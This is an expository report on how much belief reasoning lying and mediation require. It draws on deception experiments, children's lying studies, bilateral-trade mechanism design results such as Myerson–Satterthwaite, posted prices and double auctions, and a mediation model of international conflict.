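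The second experiment, with 258 participants, gave the two players different beliefs. The detector saw only some of the marbles through a window, while the liar saw the whole box and knew which part he could see. If the window showed mostly red marbles and the box was mostly blue, a claim of 8 red would look reasonable to him, though the liar knew it was unlikely. Liars based their lies much more on the detector's view than on their own. What the detector saw explained 11.9% of the variation in lies, compared with 0.3% for what the liar saw. This is better evidence of belief reasoning than the earlier experiments, because a liar who considered only what looked normal to her would have relied on her own view instead.

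Oey and colleagues conclude that players are "at least level-2 reasoners", but their data can't establish an upper bound. Level 2 here comes from game theory, where a level-0 player acts at random, and it doesn't mean second-order attribution. Their evidence is that detectors consider liars' goals and liars consider detectors' beliefs. Both are first-order attributions, because each involves a single mental state of one other person. People facing a suspicious opponent may well have reasoned more deeply, but the experiments don't show that they had to.

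### Keeping the story straight

Real listeners, unlike the detector in the marble game, can ask another question. If Bob finds the crack and Ann says she had no idea, she needs him to think (one level) that she didn't know (two). The boy who claimed to dislike chocolate with nuts had the same problem with his mother. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) makes a similar point about software agents, describing a move that can give a player away if the others know what he has seen but otherwise looks innocent.

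The best-known study of children's lies under questioning is *Lying in the elementary school years* (2007) by Talwar, Gordon and Lee. Most schoolchildren who had peeked at the answer to a quiz question denied it, but some gave themselves away when the experimenter asked more questions. Children with higher scores on second-order belief tasks were better at keeping their later answers consistent with the denial. The typical slip is to mention something an honest person in the same position couldn't know, which Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd call semantic leakage in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (2026).

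To avoid such slips, a child can reason that the experimenter thinks she doesn't know the answer, which is second-order reasoning. She could also ask herself what she would say if she hadn't looked, which takes some imagination and self-control but doesn't require attributing any thoughts to the experimenter. The correlation between second-order understanding and consistent lying fits either route, so it doesn't show that consistent lying requires second-order understanding.

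Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14. The overall correlation between theory of mind and lying was 0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation was strongest for keeping up a lie and weakest for lying spontaneously, as one would expect if being questioned makes lying more demanding. But lying was more closely related to first-order scores than to second-order scores, which is some evidence against the idea that second-order reasoning is what makes a good liar. This result may partly reflect the mix of studies, since first-order tests suit the ages at which children start to lie, and many of the studies measured whether children lied rather than how well.

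### One level above the target?

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *AVCORP* that, as a general rule, a deceiver works one order of theory of mind above the target. A target who wants to catch the deceiver then has to model how the deceiver is modelling them, which pushes both sides to higher orders. The paper assumes the rule rather than testing it. The researchers trained a language model to identify hidden villains in the board game Avalon and measured how often it accused the right players, not how deeply the villains reasoned.

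The rule holds for any liar who thinks through all of the target's reasoning. If Bob has a thought of order $n$, Ann's thought that he has it is of order $n+1$. If he only believes that the frame is sound, his thought is zero-order and hers is first-order. If he thinks that she wants him to believe it, his thought is second-order and hers is third-order.

Simulations can also build in the rule. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses computer agents that each assume their opponent reasons less deeply than they do. Such an agent can't represent an opponent deeper than itself, so it treats the opponent's moves as honest clues to what the opponent wants. An agent that reasons one level deeper predicts this and chooses moves that give false clues.

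Outside such models, the rule fails when the liar already knows what the target will believe, as the oracle does. When the rule does apply, Ann has to stay one level above the reasoning Bob is actually doing, which is often none. Bob may be capable of fourth-order reasoning and still believe Ann about the frame, because it hasn't occurred to him to doubt her. Top and colleagues describe a theory that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious. Oey and colleagues cite research finding that people detect lies with only about 54% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%.

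Going higher than that can backfire. If the burglar is more trusting than you thought, a double bluff leads him to the painting. Top and colleagues describe a different failure, using a logic that limits how deeply each person can reason. One person knows a fact and falsely says that she doesn't believe it. Her listener can't represent other people's beliefs at all, so he ignores the statement and is no more misled than before. This result assumes that a listener ignores a statement he can't follow. If he instead dropped the part about belief, so that "I believe the frame is sound" became "the frame is sound", even the shallowest reasoner could be fooled.

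### Where the regress stops

Logically, there is no highest level, since the burglar may expect a double bluff, you may expect him to expect it, and so on. In practice, people seldom go beyond one or two levels, and they may not lose much by stopping there. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) reports simulations of rock-paper-scissors and negotiation in which reasoning more than two levels deep brought no significant benefit.

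The target can also defend himself without reasoning more deeply than the liar. Alon and colleagues gave their shallower agents a way to notice when an opponent behaves unexpectedly. An agent that notices this stops trusting its model of the opponent and acts defensively, for example by quitting the game at some loss to itself. Similarly, if Ann's "final" price fell from 120 to 90 in two minutes, Bob could leave without understanding what she is up to. In the simulations, this defence deterred the deeper agents and made the outcomes more equal, though a deeper agent that knows about it can still exploit it to a limited extent.

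Too much suspicion can also be harmful. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes simulated agents so cautious that they saw trickery in a sincere partner and did worse as a result. If Ann's limit really were 90 and Bob refused to offer more than 70, they would miss a sale that both wanted.

In games of pure conflict, a player can avoid the regress by choosing at random. *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features* uses matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. Any predictable choice can be exploited, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Likewise, if you toss a coin to decide which room to name, the burglar can't outguess you however deeply he reasons. You keep the painting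 half the time without having to attribute any beliefs to him.

In bargaining, the regress can end with the seller ignoring the buyer's signals. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated buyers who learned to hide their preferences and sellers who learned to reinterpret or discard what the buyers' actions seemed to reveal. A game in *The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management* shows how discarding this information can hurt both sides. A buyer learns what an object is worth to him, from 1 to 10, and suggests a price. The seller then sets a whole-number price, and the sale goes through if it is below the buyer's value. Suppose all ten values are equally likely and the seller ignores the suggestion. Her best price is 5, which earns her 2.5 on average and requires no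 belief reasoning. The buyer can no longer deceive her, but when his value is 2, 3, 4 or 5, they miss a deal that would have left both better off.

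## Can a mediator find a zone of agreement without modelling beliefs?

If Carol, the mediator, knows that Ann would sell the bicycle for as little as 60 and that Bob would pay up to 100, she can find the zone of agreement just by checking that 60 is less than 100. Both would accept any price in between. She can treat the limits as two numbers, without considering what Ann and Bob want or what they think of each other. The difficulty is getting them to tell her their real limits.

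Suppose Carol asks each of them privately for a limit and promises to set the price halfway between the two figures, provided that Bob's is at least as high as Ann's. If both are honest, the price is 80. If only Ann lies, and says 75 instead of 60, the price rises to 87.50 and she gains 7.50. If only Bob lies, and says 70, the price falls to 65. But if Ann says 75 and Bob says 70, there is no sale, and they lose a deal worth 40 to them together. Carol compares the numbers correctly every time, but under her rule Ann gains by exaggerating as long as Bob's figure stays above hers. What Ann should say therefore depends on what she expects Bob to say, which depends on what he expects her to say.

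### Who does the reasoning?

Economists call a rule like this a mechanism, a procedure fixed in advance that turns the parties' reports or choices into an outcome. The levels of belief reasoning it requires must be counted separately for the mediator who runs it, the parties who respond to it and the designer who wrote it. Carol attributes no beliefs or other mental states to anyone when she applies the midpoint rule. Ann and Bob may each have to guess what the other is guessing. The designer, who may not be Carol, has to predict what people like Ann and Bob will do under the rule, and may have to reason through every level of their guesses about each other.

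The designer only has to do this once. After that, anyone who can follow the rules gets the benefit, including a simple computer program. But someone who reads a fraudster's script over the phone can also exploit a victim's beliefs without thinking about them. If mediation counts as zero-order because Carol can follow rules, so does lying from a script, and a fair comparison has to allow prewritten instructions for both or for neither.

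How much a recipe can achieve is a separate matter. A rule that spares everyone the guessing may do so by losing some deals.

### Why some good deals must fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly ordinary conditions, no mechanism can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The proof covers one item and two risk-neutral people, who value a sure 10 the same as an even chance of 20 or nothing. Each person knows what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, and each could fall anywhere in a range, every part of which has positive probability. The ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile. Either person can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it, and no outsider puts in money. The two are in equilibrium, meaning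 that each is doing the best they can given what the other does.

*Mechanism design with level-k types* (Kneeland, 2017) has a small example that shows where the conflict comes from. It illustrates the theorem but isn't a case of it, because each person has only two possible limits. Ann's limit is either 2 or 6 and Bob's is either 3 or 7, with equal chances. They should trade unless hers is 6 and his is 3. The price is 3 when the limits are 2 and 3, and 6 when they are 6 and 7, because these prices make lying least tempting. The only price left to choose is $p$, for when Ann's limit is 2 and Bob's is 7.

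If Bob's limit is 7 and he says so, he has an even chance of gaining $7-p$ and an even chance of gaining 1. If he claims it is 3, he gets the bicycle only when Ann's limit is 2, but then he gains 4. Honesty is at least as good for him only if $(7-p)+1 \geq 4$, so $p$ can be at most 4. When Ann's limit is 2, honesty gives her an even chance of gaining $p-2$ and an even chance of gaining 1, while claiming 6 gives her an even chance of gaining 4. Honesty is at least as good for her only if $p$ is at least 5, so no price makes honesty at least as good as lying for both of them.

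With continuous ranges, one can calculate how large the conflict is. In the standard case, the seller's limit $v_s$ and the buyer's limit $v_b$ are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The gap $d = v_b - v_s$ then has density $1-d$ for positive $d$, so if every worthwhile sale took place, the expected gain would be

$$\int_0^1 d(1-d)\,dd = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

Now consider what it takes to keep a seller honest. A seller with limit $v$ can always imitate one whose limit is slightly higher. She would then sell exactly as often as that seller and for the same money, but each sale would be worth a little more to her, because she minds less about parting with the item. To be willing to tell the truth, she must expect to gain at least that much more than the seller she could imitate. If every worthwhile sale takes place, a seller with limit $v$ sells with probability $1-v$. Adding up the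 small advantages from $v$ to 1 gives the least she must expect to gain:

$$U_s(v) \geq \int_v^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-v)^2}{2}.$$

Averaged over all sellers, this is 1/6. Buyers need another 1/6 by the same argument. Honesty on both sides therefore costs 1/3, but the sales produce a gain of only 1/6. The shortfall of 1/6 equals the minimum subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate for this case.

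If Carol were rich, she could pay the subsidy herself by buying the bicycle from Ann at Bob's figure and selling it to Bob at Ann's. Ann would get 100, Bob would pay 60, and Carol would lose 40. Ann's figure would affect whether she sells but not how much she gets, so she would have no reason to exaggerate. Honesty would be a dominant strategy for her, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. Every worthwhile sale would take place without anyone having to think about anyone else's beliefs, but Carol would lose the difference between the two figures each time. A broker who wants to make money would instead block some worthwhile sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite find that the most profitable rule for a broker in the standard case allows a sale only when the buyer's limit is at least 1/2 above the seller's, which cuts the total expected gain to 1/12.

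The theorem applies to any procedure, including a long conversation with a mediator who reasons to any depth. So if Carol learns only what Ann and Bob choose to tell her, deeper reasoning won't let her recover all the lost deals. She could do better with independent evidence about their limits, for example if she saw Ann offer the same bicycle to someone else for 65 last week. But using that evidence requires only first-order reasoning about what Ann would accept.

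The conditions exclude some real negotiations. If everyone knows that Ann's limit is below 70 and Bob's is above it, Carol can propose 70. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example where the ranges overlap but full efficiency is possible. The seller's limit is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, so a sale is worthwhile only when the seller's limit is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 always produces that sale. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that the item is worth a fixed sum of money to each person regardless of their wealth, and find that efficient trade is then sometimes possible. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend the analysis to two people negotiating over two assets.

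### A price to take or leave

Carol could also name a price herself, which economists call a posted price, and ask Ann and Bob privately whether they accept it. If she says 75, both should agree, because Ann's limit is lower and Bob's is higher. Neither can change the price by lying, so answering honestly is a dominant strategy.

In the standard case, the seller accepts a price $p$ with probability $p$ and the buyer accepts it with probability $1-p$. When both accept, the seller's limit averages $p/2$ and the buyer's averages $(1+p)/2$, so the average gain is 1/2. The expected gain is therefore

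$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/2$, where it is 1/8. That is 75% of the ideal 1/6. Neither the parties nor the mediator had to attribute a belief to anybody. The designer needed some idea of the limits that buyers and sellers usually have, which is first-order at most.

The posted price fails when both limits are on the same side of it. If Ann's limit were 80 and Bob's 130, a price of 75 would lose a deal worth 50. A badly chosen price loses more. In the standard case, setting the price at 3/4 instead of 1/2 reduces the expected gain to 3/32, or 56% of the ideal. For other distributions, McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proved that a fixed price can secure at least half of the ideal gain if the median seller's limit is below the median buyer's.

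Carol can't improve on the rule and keep these advantages. Börgers and Li (2019), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, cite a proof by Hagerty and Rogerson that posted prices, possibly chosen at random, are the only mechanisms that give both parties a dominant strategy, let either walk away without loss, and need no outside money. Under any other rule that meets the last two conditions, at least one party has to guess about the other.

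### What guessing about each other can add

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed Carol's midpoint rule, which is known as a double auction. In equilibrium, people who use it do not report honestly, and a simple trade-off determines how far they exaggerate.

Suppose a seller with limit $v_s$ thinks that the buyer's figure is equally likely to be anywhere up to some highest value $t$. If she raises her own figure $a$ slightly, she gains half the increase whenever the buyer's figure is higher, because the price is the midpoint. But she loses the whole sale, worth $a - v_s$, if the buyer's figure was only just high enough. These balance when $a - v_s = (t-a)/2$, which gives

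$$a = \frac{2v_s + t}{3}.$$

A buyer who thinks the seller's figure is equally likely to be anywhere from some lowest value $l$ upwards should likewise say $(2v_b + l)/3$. In equilibrium both guesses are right, so $t$ is the highest figure any buyer names and $l$ is the lowest any seller names. These figures come from a buyer with a limit of 1 and a seller with a limit of 0, so $t = (2+l)/3$ and $l = t/3$, which gives $t = 3/4$ and $l = 1/4$.

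There is a sale when the buyer's figure is at least the seller's, which means that the limits must be at least $(t-l)/2 = 1/4$ apart. If a sale requires a gap of at least $g$, the expected gain is

$$\int_g^1 d(1-d)\,dd = \frac{1}{6} - \frac{g^2}{2} + \frac{g^3}{3}.$$

With $g = 1/4$, that comes to 9/64, about 84% of the ideal. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can do better in this case without a subsidy, as long as people are in equilibrium and free to refuse. Ann and Bob's extra guessing therefore gains them 1/64 over the best posted price, or about nine percentage points, and better guessing could not gain them more.

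Suppose limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 150. With a limit of 60, Ann would ask for 77.50, and with a limit of 100, Bob would offer 79.17, so the bicycle would sell for 78.33. With limits of 80 and 130, where the posted price of 75 failed, the auction gives a sale at 95. But if Ann's limit were 60 and Bob's 95, she would ask for slightly more than he offered and the auction would fail, while the posted price would have worked. The auction does better on average because it loses only deals with small gains, while a posted price can also lose deals with large ones.

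Ann needs only one number about Bob, the highest figure that buyers name. If she has to find it by reasoning, she must think about what buyers expect from sellers, which depends on what sellers expect from buyers, and so on. Börgers and Li point out that infinitely many layers of belief may matter. A seller who has seen many such auctions could instead remember that buyers never name more than 112.50. The same shortcut let an experienced liar in the marble game do without recursion.

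The designer can also work out Ann's best figure for her. Carol announces that she will make a sale only if the reported limits are at least 37.50 apart, and that the price will be a third of their sum, plus 25. Honest limits of 60 and 100 give a price of 78.33, as before. The new rule is equivalent to calculating the figure each of them would have named in the auction and applying the old rule to those figures. Ann has no reason to lie about her limit, because in equilibrium she was already naming the figure that was best for her. Myerson and Satterthwaite call this the revelation principle, and it holds for any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure.

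This is the clearest case of belief reasoning being built into the rules. Carol does some arithmetic, Ann and Bob tell the truth, and only the designer has had to think about what sellers expect of buyers. But unlike with a posted price, honesty is not a dominant strategy here. It is best for Ann only if Bob is honest too and his limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 150. To check Carol's advice, Ann would have to consider both conditions, and if the designer was wrong about the range of limits, the advice would be wrong too. Crawford also notes that for most distributions other than the standard one, no equilibrium of the double auction is as good as the best available mechanism.

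### Letting one side name the price

Börgers and Li look for mechanisms that fall between a posted price and ones that require endless guessing. They call a mechanism strategically simple if each party can choose well by considering only what the other wants and assuming the other won't do anything plainly foolish. The best choice doesn't depend on what the other party believes. Börgers and Li call this reasoning the use of first-order beliefs, and it matches first-order attribution as counted in this report.

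One example starts from a posted price and treats it as a cap. Ann may lower the price or refuse to sell, and Bob then accepts or rejects her offer. Bob's dominant strategy is to accept any price up to his limit, so Ann has to consider how much he would pay, but not his beliefs about her. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) makes a related point about the double auction. If the sale takes place at the seller's asking price instead of halfway between the ask and the bid, the buyer gains nothing by misstating his value, and the seller needs only a first-order belief.

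Börgers and Li prove that in every strategically simple mechanism for a sale like this one, one person either proposes a price from the designer's list or refuses to trade, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A posted price is the special case with only one price on the list. These mechanisms exclude splitting the difference, so treating the two sides alike while letting their limits influence the price requires at least one of them to reason beyond first-order beliefs.

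They also say that the cap allows more efficient trade than the posted price it replaces, because a seller can lower her price when she thinks the buyer won't pay. That depends on how good the original price was. In the standard case with no cap, a seller with limit $v$ does best by naming $(1+v)/2$, and the expected gain from her sales is $3(1-v)^2/8$. The average over all sellers is 1/8, the same as under the best posted price. Caps between 1/2 and 1 also give 1/8. If the designer has already found the best price, Ann's first-order reasoning adds nothing. If the designer didn't know the best price and chose 3/4, letting Ann use her knowledge of buyers to lower it raises the expected gain from 3/32 to 1/8.

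The way the price is set also changes how the gains are divided. Under the best posted price, each side expects to gain 1/16. When the seller names the price, she expects to gain 1/12 and the buyer 1/24. A mediator who wants both parties to feel fairly treated may therefore prefer the posted price.

In less favourable cases, the parties still get at least 10% of the ideal gain if the better-placed side names the price. *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) proves this for any distributions of their limits. Later work raised the guarantee to 1/3.15, or about 32%, according to *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade with Samples* (2025). Typical results should be better than these worst-case guarantees, which are well below the 75% of the standard case.

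### Traders who think only a step or two ahead

Real people may not reach equilibrium in an unfamiliar auction. *Efficient mechanisms for level-k bilateral trading* (Crawford, 2021) replaces the assumption that they do with a level-$k$ model, in which level-0 traders name prices at random and traders at each higher level respond as well as they can to the level below. In experiments, most people usually reason at the lowest two or three levels above 0, and hardly anyone is at level 0 itself.

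Each of these levels is again numbered one higher than its order of attribution. A level-1 seller treats the buyer's figure as a random number and attributes no beliefs to the buyer. A level-2 seller thinks the buyer expects random figures, which is a first-order attribution.

The formula for the seller's figure still applies, with a different guess about the highest figure that buyers name. A level-1 seller thinks it is 1, so she asks for too much. A level-1 buyer offers too little, so the two trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. A level-2 seller expects these low offers, so she thinks the highest figure is 2/3 and asks for less than she would in equilibrium. Two level-2 traders need a gap of only about 1/6.

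| Procedure in the standard case | A sale requires | Expected gain | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol knows both limits | any positive gap | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best posted price | limits on either side of 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Double auction, two level-1 traders | a gap of 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |
| Double auction, level 1 with level 2 | a gap of 1/3 | 10/81 | 74% |
| Double auction, two level-2 traders | a gap of about 1/6 | about 0.15 | about 92% |
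| Double auction, equilibrium | a gap of 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |

(Crawford's 2019 draft gives 1/24 for two level-1 traders, but a required gap of 1/2 gives 1/12.)

Two people who each use first-order attribution do better in the double auction than two people in perfect equilibrium, because each overestimates the other's greed and makes allowances for it. If both thought further ahead, they would correct this mistake and lose some deals. More levels of belief reasoning therefore don't always produce more agreements, even when both parties use the same number.

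If a mediator doesn't know how her clients think, the double auction could yield anywhere between 50% and 92%. In the standard case, she can remove this uncertainty by using the version in which she asks traders for their honest limits. A level-1 trader expects random figures from 0 to 1, and honest limits follow the same distribution, so honesty is the best choice at every level above 0. This raises the result for two level-1 traders from 50% to 84%, but lowers it to 84% for two level-2 traders. Crawford also suggests keeping the auction for level-1 traders but banning buyers' figures above 3/4 and sellers' figures below 1/4. If the traders then assume that the other side's figures are random within the permitted range, they make the same offers as in equilibrium. He knows of no direct evidence that people adjust their assumptions in this way.

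With other distributions of limits, a level-1 trader's expectations no longer match what honest people report, and traders at different levels need different rules. Crawford proves that a posted price is nearly always the only option if the designer can't tell who is at which level but still wants everyone to find honesty best. It works for everyone above level 0 because nobody's choice depends on what they expect the other trader to do. In the standard case, the loss is roughly the difference between 84% and 75%, which he considers modest.

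Kneeland gets a very different result by allowing more complicated rules. People report how far ahead they reason as well as their limits, and the price can depend on both. In the earlier example, Bob needed a price of at most 4 and Ann needed at least 5. If both are at level 2, Bob believes that Ann is at level 1, so his honesty depends on the price for a level-2 buyer and a level-1 seller, which the designer can set at 4. Ann believes that Bob is at level 1, so her honesty depends on the price for a level-1 buyer and a level-2 seller, which can be 5. The two demands no longer conflict because they apply to different pairs of levels. Kneeland proves that every worthwhile sale can then take place, without a subsidy and without anyone paying more or accepting less than their limit.

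Ann and Bob each expect the price for a pair of traders other than the actual one. The rules contain nothing false, but they work only because Ann and Bob are wrong about each other. Crawford, whose mechanisms for traders of known levels sometimes do something similar, calls this "tacit exploitation of predictably incorrect beliefs" and stresses that it is for the traders' own benefit. Kneeland proves that the designer doesn't need to know exactly how far ahead each trader thinks the other reasons. A single set of rules can work for all such beliefs, provided that each trader expects the other to reason less far ahead than they do. A posted price doesn't depend on this condition.

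## When must a mediator reason about what the parties believe of each other?

A price that Carol chooses after talking to both Ann and Bob gives them information about each other, unlike a price fixed in advance. Suppose they have told her their real limits for the bicycle, a minimum of 60 for Ann and a maximum of 100 for Bob, and she proposes 80. If Ann assumes that Carol would only propose a price that both could accept, she can infer that Bob would pay at least 80, and she may refuse in the hope of getting 90. To anticipate this, Carol has to think that Ann will think (one) that Bob would pay 80 (two), which is a second-order attribution.

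If Ann can't keep bargaining after Carol's proposal, Carol can ignore what Ann infers about Bob from it. Ann only has to compare 80 with her own limit of 60, and what Bob would have paid doesn't affect her choice. Carol needs to foresee Ann's inference only when it could change Ann's answer, which can happen if the bargaining continues or if what Ann learns about Bob changes what she expects to get without a deal.

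What a country can expect without a deal often depends on how strong its opponent is, because failed talks may lead to war. Military strength is a fact about armies, so a mediator who thinks "they will conclude that their opponent is strong" is making a first-order attribution. This is one level lower than Carol's thought about Ann, just as Ann's lie about the bicycle frame was one level lower than her lie about her limit.

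### A conflict in which concealment helps

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models a mediator who has no power over two countries and no information except what they tell her. The example below uses the numbers from *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), which tested the model. The countries are disputing a prize worth 1. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. War shrinks the prize to 0.7. A strong country fighting a weak one takes all of that, while two countries of the same strength expect 0.35 each.

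A strong country therefore expects $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.35 = 0.525$ from fighting. It would reject an equal split, even though war destroys 30% of the prize. If it thinks that its opponent is strong with probability $\pi$, it will accept an equal split only when

$$0.7(1-\pi) + 0.35\,\pi \leq 0.5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \pi \geq \tfrac{4}{7}.$$

So the mediator has to raise the country's estimate from 50% to about 57%. She can't do this just by saying that the opponent is strong, because a country that knew she always said so would ignore her. Instead, she meets each country privately, asks whether it is strong, and follows a rule that both of them know:

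| What the countries tell her | What she does |
|---|---|
| Both say they are weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One says strong, the other weak | Proposes 0.7 for the strong one and 0.3 for the weak one with probability 5/8, and an equal split with probability 3/8 |
| Both say they are strong | Proposes an equal split with probability 1/2, and otherwise gives up, so that they fight |

Suppose both countries tell the truth and a strong one hears her propose an equal split. Its opponent may be strong, in which case she had an even chance of making this proposal. Or its opponent may be weak, and she is concealing that, which she does with probability 3/8. The probability that the opponent is strong is therefore

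$$\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac12}{\frac12\cdot\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac38}=\frac47,$$

which is exactly what the country needs in order to accept. If she concealed weakness any more often, strong countries would reject her equal splits.

The rule must also ensure that weak countries don't gain by lying. A weak country that admits its weakness gets 0.5 when its opponent is weak and an average of 0.375 when its opponent is strong, or 0.4375 overall. If it claims to be strong, it averages 0.625 against a weak opponent but only 0.25 against a strong one, because half the time the mediator gives up and the weak country loses everything in the war. Its overall average is still 0.4375, so it gains nothing by lying. If the mediator never gave up, lying would raise that average to 0.5625.

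War breaks out only when both countries are strong and the mediator gives up, which happens one time in eight, so the probability of peace is 87.5%. Without concealment, she would have to propose 0.7 and 0.3 every time a strong country faced a weak one. Weak countries would then be more tempted to lie, and to keep them honest she would have to give up four times in five when both countries claimed to be strong. The probability of peace would fall to 80%. In the model, the countries could reach the same 80% without her by declaring their strengths to each other and letting a public lottery decide whether the talks break down, so her whole advantage of 7.5 percentage points comes from concealment.

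Hörner and colleagues prove that the mediator does as well as an arbitrator who can impose terms once the countries have agreed to arbitration. With these numbers, the arbitrator would give a strong country 0.625 against a weak one. The mediator can't propose that split, because the strong country would realise that its opponent was weak and fight for 0.7. By mixing proposals of 0.7 and 0.5, she gives the strong country 0.625 on average without making an offer it would refuse.

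The designer of this rule has to work out what a strong country will believe about its opponent after each proposal. A computer can then apply the rule, as it can the fixed procedures for selling a bicycle. A mediator who improvises her proposals has to do this reasoning herself or rely on experience.

### Why this isn't deception

A strong country accepts an equal split with a weak opponent because the mediator has kept it from learning that the opponent is weak. She does this without deceiving it, since deceiving someone means intentionally causing or sustaining a belief that one thinks false. Both countries know the rule, so a strong country that hears a proposal of an equal split knows there is a three in seven chance that its opponent is weak, and over many such cases that probability is correct. The mediator knows more about this particular opponent, but she hasn't led the strong country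 to believe anything untrue. Unlike Kneeland's rules for bilateral trade, this rule works without either side being wrong about the other.

If the mediator announced this rule but secretly proposed an equal split every time a strong country faced a weak one, she would be deceiving the strong country. That country would still put the chance of a strong opponent at 57%, when the true figure was 33%. A mediator who felt sorry for weak countries would have a reason to do this, since it would give them 0.5 instead of 0.3. Whether she conceals openly or cheats, she needs first-order reasoning, because she has to foresee what one country will believe about the other's strength.

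### The rule in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the rule on 144 people, mostly students, who played for money. In every session, they bargained in three ways: after messaging each other, with a computer mediator that ran the optimal rule, and with another participant as mediator. The computer's rule stayed on a screen in front of everyone while they used it.

The chance of being strong was 0.5 in half the sessions and 1/3 in the other half. When the chance is 1/3, the optimal rule conceals nothing. If one participant claims to be strong and the other weak, the computer proposes 0.7 and 0.3 three times in four and otherwise makes no proposal. If both claim to be strong, it never makes a proposal.

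| | Direct messages | Participant as mediator | Computer | Computer, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of being strong 1/2** | | | | |
| Weak participants who said so | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Peace | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **Chance of being strong 1/3** | | | | |
| Weak participants who said so | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Peace | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

Weak participants were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to their opponent, as the theory predicts. But peace was no more frequent with the computer than with direct messages.

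Part of the shortfall arose because some weak participants still claimed to be strong, which made the computer give up more often. In the sessions with concealment, strong participants who had reported honestly also rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

Casella and colleagues trace these rejections to a weakness in the rule. The rule makes strong participants only just willing to accept, so the slightest dishonesty by others should lead them to reject. For example, if one in ten weak participants claims to be strong, then after a proposal of an equal split, the chance that a strong participant's opponent is also strong falls from 57.1% to 56.3%. The strong participant then does better by fighting, but only by about 0.003.

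Full honesty wouldn't be enough either, because accepting an equal split achieves nothing unless the opponent accepts too. If a strong participant expects other strong participants to refuse equal splits, only weak opponents might accept, and she would rather fight them. If every strong participant reasons this way, they all refuse, and peace falls to 56% even though nobody has lied. To know whether her rule will work, a mediator therefore has to consider what one strong participant thinks another intends to do, which is second-order reasoning. The first-order count assumes that strong participants expect each other to cooperate.

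Given the lying in the experiment, strong participants should in theory have rejected every equal split, so they were more peaceful than predicted. Their choices also weren't careless. In these sessions, 93% of participants lost less than 5% by not making the best choices when they were strong, and 64% lost less than 5% when they were weak. Together, though, these small individual mistakes led to many wars.

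That concealment is fragile can't be the whole explanation, because peace also fell far short in the sessions without concealment. The researchers suggest changing the rule so that people have a clear reason to accept. The version that reveals everything is less sensitive to a few lies, but its predicted rate of peace is 80% instead of 87.5%, and the researchers didn't test it with the 0.5 chance.

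The participants who acted as mediators did worst. They were reluctant to give up. When both sides claimed to be strong and the chance of strength was 0.5, they gave up 36% of the time, compared with 50% under the optimal rule. This is little evidence about their belief reasoning, though, because they had no training and no way to announce a rule or build a reputation. Even a mediator who had worked out the optimal rule couldn't have made the others believe she would follow it.

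### When each side hides only its own costs

A country's weakness makes war more attractive to its opponent, so concealing that weakness affects the opponent's decision. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) consider countries that already know who would probably win. Each side instead hides its own cost of fighting, which may reflect its resolve or how much it values the prize.

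In a version of their example, the first country would win a war 40% of the time and would lose 0.1 by fighting. The second would lose either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chances, and only it knows which. The first country demands a share, and the second accepts or fights. If the second would lose 0.1 by fighting, it expects 0.5 from war, so it will accept a demand of up to 0.5. If it would lose 0.5, it will accept a demand of up to 0.9. The first country can demand 0.5, which the second will always accept, or it can demand 0.9 and average $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. It demands 0.9, and half the time there is a war.

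Now suppose there is a mediator. If she passes on the second country's true cost and the first country believes her, the first will demand 0.9 whenever the cost is high. The second country will therefore tell her that its cost is low, just as it would tell its opponent. If she passes on nothing, the second country has no reason to lie to her, but the first learns nothing and still demands 0.9.

Fey and Ramsay prove that in any such conflict where the costs are private and either side can reject any settlement, the possible outcomes are the same with a mediator as with direct talks, whatever she wants and however often she goes back and forth. In their proof, the two sides replace her by each announcing its cost and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two random numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, which neither side can control alone, then use it to run whatever lottery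 the mediator would have run. If either departs from the result, both fight. This works because knowing the other side's cost doesn't change what a country can win by force. Announcing strength openly would change it, which is why Hörner and colleagues reach the opposite result.

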